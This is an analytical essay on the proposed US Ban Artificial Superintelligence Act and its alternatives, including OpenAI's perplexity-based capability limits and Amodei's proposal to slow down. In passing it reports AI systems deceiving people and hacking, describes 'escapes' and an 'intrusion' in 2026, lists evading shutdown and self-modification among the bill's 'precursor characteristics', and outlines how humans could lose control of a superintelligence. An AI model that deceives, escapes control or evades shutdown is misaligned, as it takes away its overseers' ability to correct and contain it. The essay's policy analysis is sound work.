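Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

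The ban would apply to any AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to the sponsors' press release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. It would also apply to any AI able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Nobody could develop, deploy, own or fund such a system, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01 in *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*.

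The pause would cover systems whose training used at least 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic on a chip). While it lasted, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any that weren't already released. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

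Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit a plan before development and get approval before public deployment. The plan would come close to an explanation in advance, but it would go to the department rather than the public, so the people at risk would depend on officials to find its mistakes. An expert board would advise the department, which could order a dangerous system to be taken off the internet or disabled.

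Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the proposed law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and so could people acting outside a company, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. The government could also dissolve a company and seize its assets, which the bill's sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". They compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

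In December 2026 the bill was still a proposal. Both versions had gone to committee and would lapse if they didn't pass before that Congress ended. The Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, HK01 reports, and Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers in the House, asked her party to make the pause and the ban a priority from the first day. Sanders intends to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. President Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

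### Would it cover models that already exist?

The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is low by current standards. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twice that number, so the pause would probably cover every leading model released since. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose the most serious risks. An earlier American bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, set its threshold ten times higher.

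Inspectors can check a threshold based on computing without understanding the model. Suppose a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second. A company with 10,000 such chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days, and a building that holds that many is hard to hide. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger. If developers halved the computing they needed every year, after three years a model as capable as one at today's threshold would use an eighth as much and fall below the threshold. Under the House bill, the department's secretary would adjust the threshold annually, which would help if the adjustments kept pace with such improvements.

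The ban on modifying covered systems could also backfire. Taken literally, it would stop a company from retraining a released model that had turned out to help people make weapons. The pause ought to allow changes whose only purpose is to make a model safer, though officials would have to verify that purpose.

The definition of superintelligence is harder to test than the threshold. An earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, described a ban on systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. Sanders announced the plan on 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios reports in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the earlier wording might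 have banned a product already on sale.

The version introduced three weeks later is narrower because it covers only systems that exceed human performance in most domains. Whether a system qualifies would depend on which humans the department compares it with, since a model could outperform the average adult in most subjects and still do worse than the best specialist in each. The result could also depend on how regulators count domains, such as whether they treat mathematics as one domain or twenty.

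The Statement's definition avoids some of this by requiring AI to outperform all humans at nearly everything. But a system could become uncontrollable well before then, for instance if it excelled at hacking and deception but was mediocre at some other tasks. The second half of the bill's definition, on the ability to disempower humanity, covers that case. Nobody can safely test that ability directly, so regulators would have to infer it from smaller tests.

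The bill also targets what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include an AI system deceiving people, modifying its own functions, evading shutdown, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's models showed at least two of these, hacking and deception, in 2026.

How much this matters depends on what the law would do about such models. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with these characteristics, while Stan describes one of the characteristics, a system's ability to change its own functions, as a warning sign to watch for. In Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. For today's models, removal makes more sense than a ban. No company could honestly promise that a language model will never deceive anyone, so a literal ban might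 permanently outlaw much of the industry.

### Proposals to slow down instead

Some AI company employees support the ban, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The 394 OpenAI employees who signed a petition asked only for slower development.

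Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also argued for slowing down in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match it. These evaluators can find a problem before a model's release, but under a voluntary promise the company still decides whether to act on what they find.

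In November, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. The main criterion for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the model, because, according to OpenAI, models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

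OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

Perplexity = (1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

A model that gives each correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and a better model that gives each one a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Perplexity takes little computing power to calculate and changes smoothly as models improve, so developers could tell when they were approaching a threshold.

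OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", but it is a poor measure of danger by itself. The score depends on the test text and on how the model divides text into pieces, so companies would have to agree on both. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks, such as breaking into computers, without making it any better at predicting text. Language models already predict the next word better than people do, so a perplexity score can't show how far a model's other abilities exceed ours. OpenAI says that regulators or companies should use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and much of the judgment about a model's danger would have to rest on those.

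The proposals also differ in who would judge whether a system is safe:

| Proposal | What would stop | Who would judge safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training beyond GPT-4, for at least six months | Independent experts, using rules the laboratories helped write |
| 2025 Statement | Superintelligence, until both conditions are met | Scientists and the public, through no named body |
| 2026 bill | Superintelligence permanently; other advanced AI until rules exist | A federal department with an expert advisory board |
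| Amodei's essay | Nothing automatically | Outside evaluators working inside each company |
| OpenAI's limits | Progress past a threshold, until safeguards are demonstrated | No named body |

OpenAI writes that "society must answer" how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. This is hard to dispute, but society would need an institution to give that answer and enforce it.

### The case against a ban

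Trump told the UN in September that the United States was far ahead of China and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The second claim is a reason not to stop, but the first suggests there is time for a short pause. If the United States is a year ahead, it could pause for six months and still be six months ahead. A permanent ban would outlast any lead, so competition with China is a much better argument against the ban than against a short pause. The argument also assumes that the winner could control superintelligence, since building it first would be no advantage if nobody could control it.

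The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory pause without such an agreement. This objection is reasonable, and the United States could meet it by starting with a short pause and extending it only if other countries joined.

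People could also die because of a ban if superintelligence would have cured their diseases, as Bostrom's calculations show. Casar says the bill would leave many AI systems alone, and he expects medical breakthroughs from AI. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed far fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so similar tools could continue. But researchers increasingly use the largest general models too, and the pause would stop developers from improving those models until the department had hired staff and written rules.

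The ban might also give the government too much power. The department could decide which companies may exist, and the president would appoint its head. A president could use the department to punish a company that criticised him or protect one that supported him. Companies that already held charters might also welcome rules that kept out new competitors. Without a law, though, a few executives could still take the risk for everyone. Courts, published decisions and fixed terms for the expert board could limit the department's power, while executives face few comparable limits.

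Enforcement would be easiest against large American companies, whose managers have a lot to lose. It would be harder to stop someone from modifying a model that anyone can download, and American law wouldn't bind a foreign government. These gaps matter because a single uncontrollable AI could be fatal.

The Trump administration rejects this approach. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, The Standard reports. In June 2026 Trump did set up a process for developers to share models with the government before release, but it is voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Trump also said at the UN that the country would "only encourage superintelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* suggests he didn't know the word's technical meaning, since he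 was proposing it as a better name for AI in general. The remark is therefore poor evidence that he wants machines nobody can control, but it clearly shows that he opposes the pause.

Even some people who fear superintelligence don't support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

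### Whose interests a slowdown serves

When the head of a leading AI company asks everyone to slow down, competitors tend to suspect a trick, because a slowdown protects whoever is ahead. Expensive safety rules also hurt small companies more than large ones, and warning people that a product is all-powerful helps advertise it. Musk started a new company in 2023, which made it easy to suspect that some supporters of the pause wanted time to catch up.

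OpenAI's proposal invites the same suspicion, because OpenAI chose the measure of progress and would like its competitors to follow it. OpenAI says openly that it wants shared rules so that caution doesn't put a company at a disadvantage. But a sincerely cautious company would also need shared rules, so this reason doesn't show whether OpenAI is sincere.

OpenAI made a real sacrifice with its September pause, and it has published how its perplexity scores have changed over time, which helps its rivals. A better test would be whether a company accepts a rule it can't change later and a judge it doesn't choose, even if the rule would stop it while a competitor continued. Neither Altman's promise nor OpenAI's proposal meets this test.

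The employees who support the ban are more convincing on this point, because they could lose their jobs. Their forecasts may still be wrong. Scholz thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is an existential catastrophe, while many other researchers put the chance at a few percent. But his view is hard to explain as a sales pitch.

### Testing the ban and OpenAI's limits

Permanent loss of control over a superintelligence would easily meet the first of the five tests for a halt, which is severe harm that nobody could undo. The account of how this might happen is also credible, though incomplete. Developers would train a system that could outthink them, fail to give it the goals they intended, and be unable to stop it. The escapes of 2026 showed the early steps on a small scale, but nobody has seen an AI permanently defeat human control. OpenAI itself warns, though, that something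 "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if developers gave it the right goals.

Whether the ban would lower the risk depends mostly on other countries. A treaty that included China probably would lower it. An American ban alone might slow the fastest developers without stopping the rest, and the benefit would then depend on how well safety researchers used the time. The bill would let them study existing models but not modify the large ones during the pause, which might limit what they learn.

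A ban on superintelligence passes the fourth test for now, because nobody has shown that a milder measure would keep such a system under control. The pause on every system above 10²⁵ operations is harder to justify. For those systems, a regulator could require a safety case, outside tests and a training environment with no route to the internet, and stop only the developers who failed to meet these requirements. The July intrusion is a good reason to impose them before training continues, but a model that meets them may not need to wait for a new department to be set up.

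The bill does worst on the last test. Its ban has no condition for ending, although a later Congress could repeal it. The pause has a condition, but it has little to do with safety. A president who wanted to encourage AI could staff the department quickly and approve weak rules. If the Senate refused to confirm the department's leaders, the pause could continue long after the rules were good enough. The Statement's two conditions are vague, but they concern safety and consent.

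OpenAI's limits address the same danger, so they pass the first two tests for the same reasons. They would reduce the risk only if every leading developer followed them, and the proposal includes nothing to make developers comply. They are less restrictive than a ban because development could continue up to each threshold. They also set the right kind of condition for ending a halt, since a developer would know that it had to demonstrate safeguards. But developers can't plan for the thresholds without numbers, and outsiders can't trust a demonstration of safeguards if the developer itself judges whether they are adequate.

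Combining the two proposals could fix the main faults of each. Congress could prohibit training past a stated capability threshold until an independent body had examined the developer's evidence and published its reasons. Developers would then know what they had to prove, and no company could lift the limit for itself. Superintelligence could stay prohibited until scientists and the public had accepted a specific plan for building it.
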